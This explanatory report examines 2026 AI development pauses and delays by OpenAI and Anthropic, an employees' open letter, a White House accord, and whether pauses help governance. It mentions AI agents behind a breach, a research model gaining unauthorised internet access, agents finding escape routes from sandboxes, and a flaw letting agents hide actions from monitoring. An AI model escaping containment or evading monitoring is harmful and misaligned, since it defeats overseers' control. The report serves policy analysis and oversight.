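The government could move this quickly because it already had the legal power. But in the same article, Fortune describes two months of restrictions and selective releases with few rules and little transparency. Companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials are applying them consistently. The suspension limited who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from training better ones.

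### The employees' letter

In late July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reports 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

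The signatories reasoned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given place can build AI above a specified capability level. In the group's earlier plan, countries coordinated before introducing serious rules at home, but it now thinks domestic regulation may be a good place to start. A government could then learn to measure capabilities and inspect companies without waiting for its rivals to agree.

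The letter had no deadline and nobody could enforce it. The US–China dialogue agreed two months later doesn't include inspections.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow immediately in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

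He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Competitors may find it legally difficult to agree to slow down without government support, because competition law restricts such agreements.

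Amodei also responded to the objection that people would waste the extra time. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would have had nothing relevant to study. Current models do show these problems, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

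OpenAI was considering a slowdown too. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down might also have suited it commercially.

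### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training in August after the Hugging Face breach. It announced the pause on 18 August, 29 days after tracing the breach to its own models. For two weeks, it stopped the final stage of training for models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

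A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This time OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences by having teams of AI agents look for ways out of the restricted environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Engineers fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved monitoring. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments.

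The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected the safeguards on its public products, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

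OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Unlike the 11-day pause, this delayed a product rather than the development of new capabilities. Only delaying development directly reduces the risk from a model that its developer uses in secret.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and its November delay

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

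Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, moving the start of the main training run from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said no incident had prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security by then. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, having updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

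Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes, so Anthropic may recover some of the lost time when the large training run begins.

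Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He thinks a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. For the sake of argument, he assumes that AI will go through six more generations of Claude once full recursive self-improvement begins. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total, exactly as long as the Australian government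 took to hear about the Medicare incident. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough for a legislature to pass a simple law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers more of the industry than any single company's pause. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

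The accord also doesn't require anyone to slow down, though better auditing could make a later slowdown easier to verify. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more: mandatory testing, risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, and regulators with the power to block dangerous training as well as releases.

| Measure | Length | Who could enforce it | What people did with the time |
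|---|---|---|---|
| US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | several weeks | US government | not disclosed in detail |
| OpenAI's August pause | two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | moved resources to safety |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | OpenAI | tested and repaired its isolated environments |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | at least six weeks | Anthropic | moved staff to safety, fixed security issues |
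| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per frontier model | Anthropic | no results yet |
| White House accord | no end date | nobody | did not create a delay |

### Whether the pauses let governance catch up

Supporters of a slowdown hope it would ease the pacing problem. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

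So far, no pause has been long enough to help legislators catch up. The independent reports on Hugging Face appeared 46 days after the attack began. That is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses and slightly longer than the six weeks Anthropic has promised. The Medicare hearing took 110 days to happen. Even a government that started work on the first day of one of these pauses would barely have time to read the evidence before the pause ended.

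In the one or two extra years that Amodei wants, a government could pass a law like California's or New York's, but only if it started immediately, and it probably couldn't negotiate international inspections.

The pauses increased the companies' own capacity. OpenAI found and closed escape routes from its test environments, and Anthropic assigned more people to security. These gains are useful because a company that can't contain its own agents can't comply with a law requiring it to. But OpenAI decided when its environments were safe enough to restart training, and outsiders had to rely on its judgment.

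Experience therefore partly supports the objection that people waste a pause unless they have a plan. The companies had specific problems to fix and fixed many of them within weeks. Governments had no comparable list of tasks, although the letter's signatories had asked them to draw one up before anyone needed a pause. If a longer pause began tomorrow, inspectors would still lack the right to enter most AI companies, and officials would have no agreed test for when training could resume.

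### Whether rivals carried on

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest test of the objection that rivals will carry on if one company pauses. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the pause began. Anthropic had trained the model earlier, so the launch doesn't prove that it kept training at full speed, but it was still competing for customers. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

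To deal with this problem, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only once they had adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI did its part in September, but no agreement required its competitors to join in. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer, which suggests that companies will sometimes follow one another without a formal rule.

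Short delays also seem to cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning it announced its delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came as the AI safety community was criticising the company. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

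The longer a delay lasts, the harder it is for one company or country to delay alone. Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and a year's delay would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a complete stop. Some experts answer that the United States and China could agree to verified mutual limits, as they might for nuclear weapons, but the inspection methods don't exist yet.

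In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks companies like Anthropic contribute to the race to develop AI. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also gives them a reason to speed up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, admits this tension and agrees that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without being ahead, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without abandoning its strategy.

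### What delay costs

Delay also harms people who might benefit from better AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If those cures came a year later, some people would die who would otherwise have lived. How much weight to give these people is partly a moral question, as it is in the models of when to launch superintelligence.

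The pauses of 2026 probably harmed patients very little. Doctors and scientists could keep using the models already on the market, and the delays lasted only weeks. In six weeks, models' time horizons grow by about 16 percent at METR's long-run rate, or by about 39 percent at the faster rate since 2024. Postponing that much progress hurts a company, but it is unlikely to determine when a cure for cancer arrives.

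Delay could do more harm to cyber defence. Anthropic is using Claude to help replace software from outside suppliers with more secure versions, and OpenAI's agents found flaws that human engineers had missed. If companies stop improving these models while attackers keep the ones they have, hospitals and ministries may wait longer for better protection. A pause on training the next model needn't have this effect if companies let defenders use the current ones. Hugging Face had trouble getting that kind of access in July, even though no pause was in force.
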